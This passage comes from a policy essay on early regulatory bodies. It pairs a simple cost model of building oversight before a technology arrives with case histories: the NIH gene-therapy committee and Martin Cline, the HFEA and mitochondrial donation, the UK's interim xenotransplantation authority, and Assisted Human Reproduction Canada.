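| 0.05 | 20 years | 3.63 | 9.06 | Build |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.98 | 49.08 | Build |

At λ = 0.01, an early body would almost always be ready in time, but the government would pay for it for a century on average. That costs 200 and prevents 196 worth of harm, so waiting is slightly better. Building early is better only if the average wait is shorter than about 98 years. Discounting at 3% a year lowers this break-even point only a little, to about 87 years, because it multiplies the left side of the condition by 0.89.

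At λ = 1, as might be true of the next generation of frontier models, building early is clearly worthwhile but does not achieve much. A government that begins at once still leaves the technology unsupervised for about three of the four years it takes to set up the body. If it instead waited until the technology arrived but halved L to two years, only two years would go unsupervised. For a technology that is about to arrive, setting up a body quickly can matter more than starting early.

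The harm h should include only what the body would prevent, and c should include the value of any useful research it blocks. An advisory committee that prevented a tenth of the harm would have an h of 5, and at λ = 0.05 it would be worth building early only if it cost less than about 0.9 a year. If an early regulator's restrictions raised c to 20, the government should wait at λ = 0.05. In this model, the case for an early office is therefore much stronger than the case for early prohibitions.

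### If the early body turns out to be the wrong one

A body might prepare for one technology and get another. Let q be the probability that the early body proves useless, so that the government must replace it at a one-off cost of K when the technology arrives. The government has then paid for the early body and still goes through L unsupervised years. The expected benefit falls to (1 − q)h(1 − e^(−λL))/λ, and the expected cost rises to c/λ + qK. Multiplying by λ again gives

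(1 − q)h(1 − e^(−λL)) > c + qλK

If q = 0.5 and K = 5, the government should still build early at λ = 0.05, because the left side is 4.53 and the right side is 2.13. At λ = 0.02, the left side is 1.92 and the right side is 2.05, so it should wait, although it would have built early if it had been sure of creating the right body. This uncertainty reduces the break-even wait from about 98 years to about 47.

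The replacement cost has little effect on this result. At λ = 0.02, the early body would fail the test even if replacing it were free, because a 50% chance of being useless halves its expected benefit. A government unsure what form a technology will take should therefore worry more about whether what the body learns will still be useful than about the cost of reorganising it. For heritable editing, q is probably fairly low for knowledge of embryos and higher for knowledge of any particular editing tool.

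### What the model leaves out

Because λ is constant, a government that is right to wait today is right to wait until the technology arrives. But real governments often get a warning, as they did in the three years before He Jiankui's announcement. A government that could count on three years' warning, and began building when it came, would leave the technology unsupervised for one year instead of four. Building before the warning could prevent only that one unsupervised year. If λ now stands for the yearly chance of the warning, L in the condition falls from 4 to 1, and the break-even wait falls from about 98 years to about 24. A reliable warning is therefore a strong argument for waiting, but only if somebody is watching for it and the legislature acts when it comes.

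The model also assumes that harm accrues at a steady yearly rate, but some harms are irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook, analyzes this problem for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate may tip quickly. The studies it cites find that irreversible damage usually outweighs the value of waiting. Raising h adds a catastrophe to the simple model, but the result is then very sensitive to a guess, so anyone free to choose h can get whatever answer they like. With h ten times as large, for example, the government should build early even for a technology that is 900 years away on average.

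The model also leaves out political opportunities. It assumes that a government can begin whenever it wants and that the set-up time L is the same before and after the technology arrives. Mittenzwei and colleagues instead treat policy change as practically impossible in any period when the government does not meet to negotiate, which is closer to how legislatures behave. If an industry had organised by the time the technology arrived and stretched the set-up time from four years to eight, building early would be the better choice even at λ = 0.01. But a scandal can also make lawmakers act faster, as the cloning of Dolly did in Britain. If the shock of a first use cut the set-up time to one year, the government should wait even at λ = 0.05.

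Finally, the body may change when the technology arrives. In *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth*, Anderlini, Felli and colleagues model research spending, and therefore the chance of a discovery, as depending on the law that investors expect. An early body may lower λ by discouraging investment if it seems likely to forbid the technology, or raise λ if it offers a clear route to approval. Adding this effect to the model would require first deciding whether heritable editing is desirable, because that determines whether a later arrival counts as a benefit.

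## Did early oversight work when the technology arrived?

Early oversight rests on the assumption that a body already in place when a technology arrives will prevent harm. Two cases test this assumption, though imperfectly. In the United States, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) prepared to review human gene therapy several years before doctors gave the first approved treatment. In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) was 25 years old when Parliament let it license mitochondrial donation. However, a rogue experiment preceded the American preparations, and British clinics had practised in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for more than a decade before the HFEA existed.

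### Martin Cline's experiment

In July 1980, Martin Cline, who ran the haematology department at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA. The patients, a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. Cline mixed some of their blood cells with DNA, irradiated part of their bone marrow to make room for the treated cells, and returned the cells.

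In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a federal bioethics commission in 1997, Cook-Deegan describes what went wrong. Cline had asked his university for permission 14 months earlier. One committee protected patients and another enforced NIH's recombinant DNA rules, and each waited for the other to act. Cline then offered to cut the DNA into fragments so that the recombinant DNA rules would not apply, although this would arguably have made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work. Four outside experts judged the experiment premature, and the university rejected it the day after Cline finished treating the Italian patient. He had used intact recombinant DNA after telling both patients that he would not.

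Cline's work came to light through colleagues' gossip rather than an inspection. He denied it when an NIH ethicist telephoned him, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of department, lost several grants, and for three years had to show the investigators' report to anyone reviewing his proposals. NIH could punish him for work done abroad because its rules covered any experiment using DNA that had been made with federal money, and any researcher whose university had signed its agreement on human subjects. Funding conditions can therefore be used to punish a scientist who leaves the country, as long as he wants to come back and apply for grants. But NIH punished Cline only after he had treated his two patients, who later did well on conventional treatment.

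### A new job for an old committee

NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, after leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments. By 1982 the laboratory work had proved generally safe and the committee was running out of work. That year a presidential bioethics commission published *Splicing Life*. The report was partly a response to a letter from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders, who complained that no government body was adequately overseeing genetic engineering. The commission compared somatic gene therapy to a bone marrow transplant and treated inherited changes separately. It also suggested that the NIH committee might review experiments on patients.

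The committee had little to do when it took on this work, and critics of early regulation fear that an agency in that position will look for work. But the idea came from outside the committee, and Cline had already shown that somebody needed to do the job.

In 1984, NIH appointed a working group of four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two public policy experts. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the 15 members felt some urgency at their first meeting that October, because of the Cline case and because several laboratories were preparing experiments of their own. The group wrote the "Points to Consider", published by NIH in 1985, which listed over a hundred questions that researchers would have to answer about a proposed trial.

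The committee approved its first clinical protocol in 1988, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). The study used a gene only to mark cells, and its investigators had been reluctant to hand over safety information. In 1990, researchers carried out the first approved gene transfer to treat a patient, a child with a severe immune deficiency. By then the committee had revised its questions twice in five years. By the end of 1996 it had considered 149 protocols.

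Cook-Deegan thinks the arrangement worked because a national committee could stand up to a researcher who was prominent at his own university. Cline's university had let him reject reviewers who competed with him, while NIH could call on the best experts in the country and question researchers in public, with reporters present. This favourable assessment comes mostly from people close to the committee. LeRoy Walters, who chaired the working group, later wrote its history with Cook-Deegan and Eli Adashi.

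The FDA had also decided in 1984 that it would regulate gene therapy products, so American patients would have had some protection even without the committee. The committee added openness, a wider range of expertise and a list of questions that researchers could read in advance. These additions may have mattered more than they seem to, since the Office of Technology Assessment thought at the time that somatic gene therapy differed from other medicine mainly in how much public attention it attracted.

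### The 1985 refusal

The working group also had to decide what to do about genetic changes that children could inherit. In 1983, 51 religious leaders and theologians had signed a letter against engineering the human germline, and in 1985 a campaign group, the Council for Responsible Genetics, asked for a ban. On 1 April 1985, a biologist, an ethicist and a lawyer from the working group drafted a policy that stopped short of a ban. The committee would consider treatments that affected only the patient, but it would not "at present" entertain proposals to alter the germline. The full committee approved an edited version a month later.

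The drafters wanted to protect somatic research by showing the public that the committee was not opening the way to inherited changes. They also wanted to be able to change their minds, and the words "at present" in the refusal let the committee do so by public notice, without waiting for a legislature. The committee never did, and the refusal, a compromise reached over lunch, lasted almost 34 years. A 1989 revision moved it to the start of its paragraph, NIH last reprinted it in 2016, and it lapsed on 26 April 2019, when the committee's oversight role ended.

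The "Points to Consider" bound only researchers who depended on NIH funding, because they were an appendix to NIH's research guidelines, which were conditions on its grants. NIH never issued the guidelines as federal regulations, which could have applied to everyone.

From 1996, the refusal added little even for the researchers it did bind. That year Congress began to bar NIH from funding research that destroys embryos or the creation of embryos for research, so scientists who depended on NIH could not have paid for embryo editing anyway. When NIH's director explained in April 2015 why the agency would not fund such work, he cited the congressional ban first, then the committee's refusal, then the FDA's authority.

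Nobody altered the human germline in the 1980s and 1990s, probably because nobody knew how to do it safely rather than because the rules prevented it. The result was the same under three very different rules. Germany made germline alteration a crime, the UK had a licensing authority that could not permit it, and the United States merely declined to consider it. By 1997, regulators around the world had approved more than 200 gene therapy protocols, all confined to cells that do not produce eggs or sperm.

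The first serious American proposal for an inherited change fell outside the committee's remit. In 1995, Donald Rubinstein and colleagues outlined a way to prevent mitochondrial disease by moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg. The technique needed no recombinant DNA, so researchers could have gone ahead without consulting the committee. Cook-Deegan still praised the American approach, because the committee could have accepted such a case by announcing a change of policy, whereas Germany would have had to rewrite its criminal law. He also relayed a report that a private institution had already started a pregnancy using this or a similar technique. The committee could not have stopped it because its authority depended on the laboratory method used, even though the public was concerned about what children would inherit.

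The committee's offer to review gene therapy also forestalled a new agency for human genetics, which several leaders in Congress wanted in the mid-1980s, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. An agency created by statute could have covered private clinics, but it might also have been much more rigid. Cook-Deegan argues that the inflexible laws on recombinant DNA some people wanted in the 1970s would have been a serious error, since the feared hazards did not prove substantial. The United States quickly got a flexible committee, and its success then removed the pressure for a stronger body.

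### The FDA takes over

A body that exists by administrative decision is also easy to shrink. By the mid-1990s the FDA was reviewing the same protocols as the committee, and in 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee as redundant. Pink Sheet's *NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Should Continue to Review Gene Therapy* reported that an expert group reviewing the committee's future had agreed that questions about germline therapy were a reason to keep it. NIH kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and gave up the power to approve trials. Researchers could now apply to the FDA in confidence, while the committee discussed novel protocols in public and offered advice.

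In 1999, an 18-year-old volunteer named Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene transfer trial. Investigators found several shortcomings in the trial's oversight. The next year, the FDA announced a new plan for monitoring trials, and NIH arranged for the committee to advise before hospitals' review boards decided.

Gelsinger's death is weak evidence against the handover to the FDA. He died two years after NIH's guidelines confirmed it, but the committee had approved the trial in 1995, when it still had the power to refuse. Unlike the committee, the FDA had the legal authority to stop any trial in the country. A single death cannot show which arrangement was safer, and nobody ran the two side by side.

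The committee's closure was more clearly mistimed. The United States had this oversight body decades too early for heritable editing, and the committee lost its oversight role just as the technology arrived, five months after He Jiankui's announcement. Two years later, no other federal body was reviewing such protocols in public, and Walters and his co-authors want a new commission to fill that gap.

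### IVF before the HFEA

When Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in 1978, the British government had no body to oversee the technique. In 1982 it appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Her report, published in 1984, recommended a statutory authority to license clinics and embryo research, and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos in the laboratory. Parliament did not pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act until 1990. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and issued guidelines but had no legal power to close a clinic that ignored them.

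Like the American committee, this voluntary British authority relied on cooperation. But the American committee's offer made a new law seem unnecessary, while the British authority was a stopgap for a law that the Warnock report had already recommended and that later passed.

IVF developed differently in the United States, where officials let an oversight body lapse. Federal regulations barred funding for IVF research unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board began work in 1977 and found some of this research acceptable, but the health secretary never adopted its recommendations. In 1980, officials diverted its budget to the presidential commission that later wrote *Splicing Life*. Without a board to conduct reviews, the requirement in effect banned federal funding. The research moved to private clinics, where, as Cook-Deegan explains, the government could neither control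 nor monitor it. As of 2020, US clinics still needed no regulatory approval to offer assisted reproduction, according to the National Academies.

The HFEA was therefore late for IVF but early for mitochondrial donation, and only the mitochondrial part of its history counts as early oversight.

| Technology | Oversight in place | First use | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatic gene therapy, United States | 1985 | 1980 (Cline); 1990 (approved treatment) | Late for Cline, five years early for approved treatment |
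| IVF, United Kingdom | 1985 (voluntary); 1991 (statutory) | 1978 (first birth) | Late |
| Mitochondrial donation, United Kingdom | 1991 (HFEA at work); 2015 (power to license it) | First births confirmed in 2023 | Early |
| Heritable editing, United States | 1985 to 2019 (refusal to review) | None known there; 2018 in China | Early, but gone when needed |

But Parliament did not create the HFEA for mitochondrial donation. The authority already had fertility clinics to inspect while that technique was experimental, and most of its funding now comes from fees on licences and IVF treatment. In the earlier model, the extra cost c of having a body ready for mitochondrial donation was close to zero, because the country needed the body anyway. The British case is therefore good evidence for giving a future technology to a regulator that already oversees a related one, but much weaker evidence on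 whether a new office could stay competent for decades with nothing to license.

### Mitochondrial donation, step by step

The 1990 Act did not let the HFEA approve mitochondrial donation. In 1997, Cook-Deegan concluded that the HFEA probably could not license the technique, because it would alter an embryo's genetics. Parliament amended the Act in 2008 so that the government could permit the technique by regulation. Expert panels convened by the HFEA then reviewed the safety evidence several times. In 2015, Parliament passed regulations that allowed the technique only for avoiding serious mitochondrial disease. The National Health Service (NHS) opened a treatment programme in Newcastle in 2017.

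The procedure then required a licence for the clinic, another for the practitioner who performed it, and approval of each patient by an HFEA committee. The HFEA (2025) says patients qualify only if they run a very high risk of passing on a serious disease. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients.

The Newcastle team uses pronuclear transfer. The team fertilises the patient's egg and a donor's egg, then waits 8 to 13 hours until each contains two pronuclei, which hold the chromosomes from the egg and the sperm. It removes the pronuclei from the donor's egg and replaces them with the patient's. A little fluid containing some of the patient's faulty mitochondria is carried over with her pronuclei. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* that this remnant is a worry because, in about a fifth of the stem cell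 lines made from such embryos, it multiplied until it had entirely replaced the donor's mitochondrial DNA.

The team reported its first detailed results in July 2025. By then, 32 women had approval, and 25 had gone through egg collection. The clinic fertilised eggs from 22 of them, and eggs from 19 were usable for pronuclear transfer. Seven women had given birth to eight children, including a pair of identical twins, and an eighth woman was pregnant.

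Five of the eight children had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood at birth. The others had 5%, 12% and 16%, all below the level expected to cause disease. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) describes all eight as developing normally. One child had high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, both of which responded to treatment, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that went away by itself. The researchers could not tell whether the procedure had contributed to either illness, because IVF and the mothers' own health also carry risks. They have since added a heart check for every child born this way.

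These are good results, but eight children are very few. If one child in ten were going to develop a serious problem, there would still be a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of the first eight would. The team also tested only blood and urine, which may not reflect the heart or brain. When it reported, only two of the children had had the full developmental assessment at 18 months.

### What the HFEA contributed

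The HFEA approved all 32 applications it had decided by the time of the report. This is consistent with the fear that a body created to approve a technology will approve it, but a careful authority might have done the same, because the clinic had already screened the patients. The clinic received 196 referrals, and many women withdrew, conceived naturally or were not well enough for IVF. It offered another 36 women embryo testing, a much older technique that can find embryos with low levels of faulty mitochondria. Judging how careful the HFEA was would require seeing how it handled a weak application, and the clinic may never have sent it one.

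The layers of permission produced unusually complete evidence. Because only one clinic had a licence and every patient needed approval, the published results include the women whose treatment failed as well as those who had children. For example, 20% of embryo transfers after pronuclear transfer led to a confirmed pregnancy, compared with 39% after embryo testing. A clinic that advertised only its successes would not have revealed this difference. The groups also differed in other ways, because women with the highest levels of faulty mitochondria had pronuclear transfer.

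The HFEA was slower to share what it knew. It publishes its licensing decisions, but in 2023 it said only that fewer than five children had been born, according to Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three ‘Parents’* (2023), and few details about their health were available for another two years. Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* criticises this silence. With so few families involved, more detail might have identified them. Still, the American committee had discussed gene therapy protocols and their side effects in open meetings. Britain chose a stronger regulator, but the results received less public scrutiny.

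Some scientists thought Parliament had acted too soon. In 2016 the biologist Paul Knoepfler, quoted in BioEdge, called the vote "more political than scientific" and wanted several more years of data before anyone tried the technique. In *Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead* (2025), he described the results as encouraging. Having a licensing authority was an advantage because Parliament could accept the technique in principle and leave the HFEA to decide when the evidence was good enough for a first patient.

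### The missing comparison

Ideally, one would judge how much the HFEA mattered by comparing Britain with a country that has similar clinics and a similar health service but no such authority. The United States doesn't allow that comparison, because Congress's budget rider prevents American clinics from lawfully offering mitochondrial donation. Comparing the two countries would show what patients who want treatment lose under a ban, but not what happens when clinics offer the technique without a regulator.

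Clinics outside the UK offer a rough comparison. In 2016, when the UK had a law on mitochondrial replacement but no treatment programme, an American doctor went to Mexico to create a child using the technique. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* reports that a more recent investigation by *Nature* found clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine advertising it to women without mitochondrial disease. The clinics charge more than £5,000 per embryo transfer and claim that the technique rejuvenates older eggs. The investigators found no high-quality study to support this claim.

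British law forbids using mitochondrial replacement to treat infertility, and the restriction seems to have held in Britain, although a fertility counsellor told BioNews that more British patients were asking about the treatment. The restriction may also harm infertile women. Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that recent studies show the treatment can help these women and that similar barriers in the United States deprive them of it. The evidence so far is weak. One pilot study abroad led to six births but had no control group, and Hyslop and colleagues mention that one of six babies born after a related procedure for infertility had 40% to 60% of the mother's own mitochondrial DNA. That level would be alarming in a family with mitochondrial disease. A controlled trial might show that Macintosh is right about infertility, but a British clinic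 could not lawfully run one.

Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 and may eventually provide a better comparison of results. But it also regulates the technique, so this would compare two supervised systems. Evidence about unsupervised treatment would have to come from clinics that have no duty to follow up on the children or publish their failures.

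## What happens to a body whose technology arrives late?

The HFEA could wait for mitochondrial donation because it had fertility clinics to inspect in the meantime. The UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority (UKXIRA) had no other work to do while it waited. The British government announced it in January 1997 to oversee transplants from animals to people, which a Cambridge company had hoped to begin in 1996. When ministers closed it in December 2006, nobody in the country had received such a transplant. Fifteen years later, surgeons in Maryland transplanted a pig's heart into a living patient.

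### Pig organs and pig viruses

Xenotransplantation means putting live cells, tissues or organs from an animal into a person. Its main attraction is that it could increase the supply of organs. Each year 400 to 500 people on British waiting lists die for lack of a human organ. Surgeons tried chimpanzee kidneys in the 1960s. One patient lived for nine months, but the others died within weeks or a few months. By the mid-1980s researchers were turning to pigs, whose organs are a better size.

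The human immune system can destroy an unmodified pig organ within minutes. In the early 1990s the Cambridge company Imutran bred a pig called Astrid with a human gene meant to weaken this attack. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* reports that Imutran later put hearts from such pigs into ten monkeys, and two survived for more than 60 days.

Rejection of a pig transplant threatens only the patient, but a pig virus that adapted to the patient might spread to relatives, hospital staff and the public. Pigs can carry viruses that do them no harm, and transplant patients take drugs that weaken their defences. Porcine endogenous retroviruses were especially worrying because they are part of the pig's DNA, so breeders cannot remove them by keeping the animals clean. A dying patient might reasonably accept this risk, but strangers would share it without being asked, which is a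 good reason for a national body to decide rather than the patient's hospital.

### From the Kennedy report to four applications

In 1996 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics called for an advisory committee on xenotransplantation to be set up immediately. That summer a government advisory group, in what became known as the Kennedy report, similarly called for a national standing committee to supervise the field, and eventually a statute to give that committee legal authority.

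The health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, accepted the group's recommendations in January 1997. The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, described his announcement as an effective ban while officials assessed safety and ethics. UKXIRA, under Lord Habgood, would regulate the field "until there is a suitable opportunity for primary legislation", but no such legislation followed.

UKXIRA advised ministers on each proposed trial, gathered evidence about safety and judged whether researchers had met the Kennedy group's conditions. Beyleveld, Finnegan and Pattinson explain in *The Regulation of Hybrids and Chimeras in the UK* that its decisions were not legally binding and that the guidance behind it covered only the NHS. But NHS doctors' contracts obliged them to follow that guidance, and the General Medical Council could strike off doctors who ignored the Council's own guidance. A surgeon who defied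 UKXIRA would therefore have risked his career, but he probably would not have faced prison.

UKXIRA received few applications. By February 1999, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, it had received one application that met its requirements and had told another applicant to resubmit. Wright's *Book Review* (2006) counts four applications between 1998 and 2003. UKXIRA approved none, mostly because the applicants had not supplied enough information.

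UKXIRA also worked on rules for patients. Progress Educational Trust's *UK's first xenotransplantation license imminent* reported draft proposals under which recipients would promise never to have children, use barrier contraception for life and accept monitoring of their sexual partners. The Foundation for Science and Technology reported that one speaker at a meeting in 2000 asked whether anyone could realistically live this way. Attendees also heard that UKXIRA was trying to set standards strict enough to guard against another epidemic like HIV, but not so strict that research would move abroad.

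UKXIRA's third annual report, published in early 2001, warned that the prospect of whole-organ transplants within a useful time "may be starting to recede" (quoted in Woolf, 2001, *Pig organ transplants 'too risky' for humans*). It also suggested that stem cells might offer an alternative. Yet the Progress Educational Trust noted that the same report opposed a moratorium on trials and still thought xenotransplantation might become "a viable treatment within a worthwhile timeframe". UKXIRA's uncertainty was sensible, given the field's poor record of forecasting. In 1969 the Nobel laureate Peter Medawar had suggested that animal organs might solve the shortage in less than 15 years, and the Nuffield Council had expected the first pig transplants in 1996.

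The 2001 report is also evidence against the fear that an agency with little to do will exaggerate the need for its work. In it, UKXIRA insisted that the danger of infection was real but told ministers that the technology it was set up to oversee might not arrive.

In July 2003 a health minister told Parliament that nobody had yet approved a human trial, and that no relevant organ research was licensed under the law on animal experiments (Hansard, 2003). UKXIRA's last annual report covered the period to September 2003. According to the notes of its thirty-second meeting, in May 2006, "very little" was going on.

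UKXIRA probably deserves only modest credit for the lack of failed transplants in Britain. Pig organs survived in monkeys for two or three months at best, so early patients would probably have died soon after surgery. But Imutran had already postponed its operations to wait for the Kennedy report before UKXIRA was set up. There is also little sign that UKXIRA's caution held the science back. Research left Britain by the early 2000s, but even less cautious countries did not transplant pig organs into patients until scientists had better ways of altering the pigs.

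### Closure by written statement

The government abolished UKXIRA in a written statement to Parliament on 12 December 2006. It said that there had been no xenotransplants in Britain and that it expected very few in the next few years (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2006). European medicines law and the British clinical trials regulations of 2004 now dealt specifically with xenotransplantation, so the government considered that UKXIRA had "completed its work".

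This argument was reasonable because UKXIRA was an interim body, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which approves drug trials, had binding powers that UKXIRA lacked. If a trial needed the MHRA's permission, that requirement applied both inside and outside the NHS, and anyone who went ahead without permission could go to prison.

In 2007, Sheila McLean and Laura Williamson called the abolition of UKXIRA a mistake. Their 2005 book on xenotransplantation had warned that it would be "significantly hampered" without statutory backing. They said that the Kennedy report had recommended a statutory national body, but that the government had replaced UKXIRA with guidance that paid too little attention to the wider ethical problems. McLean had been a member of UKXIRA from 1997 to 2002. It had also commissioned a legal and ethical review from her. According to Hansard,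 an MP was still asking ministers to publish that review in July 2003, after two companion reviews on infection and physiology had appeared.

Critics objected most strongly to what the new guidance allowed. It set out three routes by which a xenotransplant could reach a patient. A trial of a medicinal product needed approval from both the MHRA and an ethics committee, while other research on NHS patients needed approval only from an ethics committee. A doctor offering experimental treatment outside research could go to a clinical governance committee, although the guidance advised against this and UKXIRA had insisted that every xenotransplant count as research.

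The choice of route depended on whether a pig's kidney counted as a medicine. The lawyer Sara Fovargue thought whole organs might fall under the trials regulations. Beyleveld and colleagues doubted it, because a working kidney is not an "active ingredient" in the pharmaceutical sense, and because the same reasoning would also classify experimental transplants between people as drug trials. If they were right, the MHRA had no authority over the operations that had led the government to create UKXIRA.

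### The pigs return

Genetic engineering eventually revived xenotransplantation. In 2003 scientists produced pigs without the sugar that human antibodies attack most strongly. Breeders later combined ten changes in one line of pigs, switching off four of the pigs' own genes and adding six human ones. *An update on the ethical, legal, and technical challenges of translating xenotransplantation* (Thom, Ayres and Cooper, 2023) describes how David Bennett, who had only weeks to live, received a heart from a gene-edited pig in January 2022. He lived another 60 days.

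The pig had tested negative several times for porcine cytomegalovirus, a more ordinary virus than the porcine retroviruses feared in 1997, but Bennett later tested positive. Researchers were still investigating whether the virus affected his illness. The retroviruses now look less frightening, since nobody has found a case of one passing to a person and scientists can inactivate them by gene editing.

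The early American operations on living patients relied on the FDA's compassionate-use scheme, which does not require doctors to publish their results. Formal trials followed, and *Governance, Regulation and Public Trust in Xenotransplantation* (Fovargue, 2025) describes two of them. The first kidney trial will start with six patients and may grow to 50. The other trial uses a pig liver outside the body to filter patients' blood, starting with four patients and perhaps reaching 20. Both trials pause for monitoring committees to review the results. Ravanan (2026) reports that the FDA has since approved a heart trial too, and that trials are under way in the United States and may extend to Britain within a few years.

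The health department had asked a group of experts, under its Implementation Steering Group for Organ Utilisation (ISOU), what Britain would need to transplant whole animal organs. In December 2025, 19 years after UKXIRA closed, ISOU (2025) reported that existing legislation did not cover such organs. The MHRA regulates drugs, devices and animal cells, while the Human Tissue Authority regulates human organs, so neither covers a pig's kidney. Beyleveld and colleagues had suspected this gap.

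The group wanted ministers to restore and update the 2006 guidance, class all xenotransplants as medicinal products, and make the MHRA the lead regulator and fund it adequately. It said the first British patients should be adults in clinical trials. It also asked for a time-limited advisory committee, because it thought no existing body could coordinate the departments involved. Ministers accepted the recommendations, and by March 2026 the health department had committed to creating the committee, according to ISOU (2026). The committee would take over UKXIRA's advisory role and, like UKXIRA, would be temporary, but this time a regulator with strong legal powers would work alongside it.

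### Is the lost body missed?

Thom and colleagues say UKXIRA gave Britain one of the most robust and forward-thinking regulatory environments in the world. They want a new regulator to have the same mix of clinical, scientific, legal, ethical, religious and animal-welfare expertise. But keeping UKXIRA open would have meant funding it for another 15 years before the Maryland operation, and even longer before any operation in Britain.

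The expertise was also fairly easy to reassemble. The new group's terms of reference, ISOU's *UK Xenotransplantation sub-group*, lists 15 members, including transplant surgeons, specialists in animal infections, patients, Fovargue as legal expert, and representatives of the MHRA and the Human Tissue Authority. They were to meet every two months for about a year, unpaid. This weakens the argument that expertise takes years to build, at least for an advisory committee in a country with good universities. Building a regulator that has to inspect pig farms and test patients for new viruses would take longer.

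The response still took more than four years, from Bennett's operation to the department's commitment to a new committee. The American operations gave Britain the kind of warning that, in the illustrative model, justified waiting. Britain acted on it late, but no British surgeon attempted a transplant in the meantime.

More seriously, UKXIRA left work unfinished that it could have completed while it had no patients. It raised the question of lifelong surveillance in the 1990s, and that question is still open. Fovargue explains that people in a trial normally have the right to withdraw, and that public health laws tend to apply to confirmed illness rather than possible infection. It is therefore unclear whether anyone could make a recipient continue with blood tests after ten healthy years. Parliament could have debated this before any transplant took place. Some tests for pig infections also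 remain unvalidated in human recipients, although scientists might have struggled to validate them without any recipients.

On balance, ordinary regulators should be enough to approve trials once the law clearly gives them authority over whole organs. The public seems to agree. In a 2024 survey of 3,193 British adults, approval by an independent organisation like the MHRA was the measure that most respondents thought would encourage them to consider an animal organ. The government erred in 2006 by closing UKXIRA, the specialist body, before making sure that its successor's powers covered everything UKXIRA had watched. A clause defining animal organs and an official required to review the field every few years would have cost far less than keeping UKXIRA.

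### Assisted Human Reproduction Canada

Canada created a body that also achieved little, but the technology it oversaw was already in daily use. In the 1990s a royal commission urged the country to set up an independent commission to license and monitor reproductive technologies. Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in 2004, after 15 years of policy development by the count of Impact Ethics, a bioethics blog. Assisted Human Reproduction Canada was established in January 2006, and its first president took office a year later. The agency had to enforce the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on human cloning, and license "controlled activities" in fertility medicine.

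The agency could not start licensing until the government had written regulations on how to issue licences. A critic quoted in the Maclean's article *The agency was largely useless but its shuttering curtails federal oversight* said there were no such regulations and blamed the health ministry. *Government shutters agency that oversees Canada's fertility and assisted reproduction industry* (Blackwell, 2012) reported that the agency made the same complaint. The government answered that it had to wait for the courts to rule on Quebec's challenge to the Act.

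The Supreme Court ruled five to four in December 2010 that fertility treatment and doctors' record-keeping were matters for the provinces, which run health care. Global News' *Like Supreme Court, reactions divided on fertility industry ruling* described the decision as gutting the agency. But according to testimony published by openparliament.ca, the agency could continue everything it had been doing. The court had taken away licensing powers that the agency had never been able to use.

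Before it closed, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada had put into effect a rule on donors' consent, held an international meeting on patients who travel abroad for treatment, and given information to patients and clinics. This work cost about 10.5 million Canadian dollars a year. The government announced the closure in its March 2012 budget, citing the court's ruling, and passed the agency's remaining duties to the health ministry. Downie and Baylis, in *The Tale of Assisted Human Reproduction Canada*, accept that the ruling was part of the reason but also blame a series of squandered opportunities to regulate. The ruling cannot explain everything, since the agency had already existed for almost five years when the court issued it.

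Closing the oversight body posed a greater risk to patients in Canada than in Britain. Blackwell linked the Canadian fertility industry to a boom in risky multiple births and an underground trade in eggs, semen and surrogacy. Britain had no comparable trade in pig organs when UKXIRA closed.

### Late technology or missing power?

Both bodies looked idle, and their governments closed them partly for that reason, but the two bodies had different problems. UKXIRA's main problem was that the technology was late. Even if Parliament had given it a statute in 1997, it would still have received a handful of weak applications and then almost none. Canada's agency lacked usable legal power. Clinics were already treating patients, so better timing would not have helped, but the agency could have begun licensing those clinics if it had received regulations in 2007.

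A government with an idle regulator can therefore check whether anyone is carrying out the activity it was set up to regulate. If nobody is, the technology is probably late, and the government can shrink the regulator at little risk as long as its legal powers pass intact to somebody else. If clinics or companies are carrying out the activity every day without a licence, closing the regulator leaves the public with even less protection.

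The Canadian case also shows that the statutory footing McLean and Williamson wanted has limits. A statute would probably have given UKXIRA binding authority over private clinics and made it harder to abolish with a written statement. But Canada's agency had a statute, and Parliament still abolished the agency through a budget bill. The statute also did not settle whether the federal government or the provinces had the right to regulate. The federal government can ask the Supreme Court whether a law is constitutional without waiting for a challenge. If it had done so in 2004, it could have learned which powers belonged to the provinces before it hired a president and a board.

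## What would a national body for heritable genome editing do?

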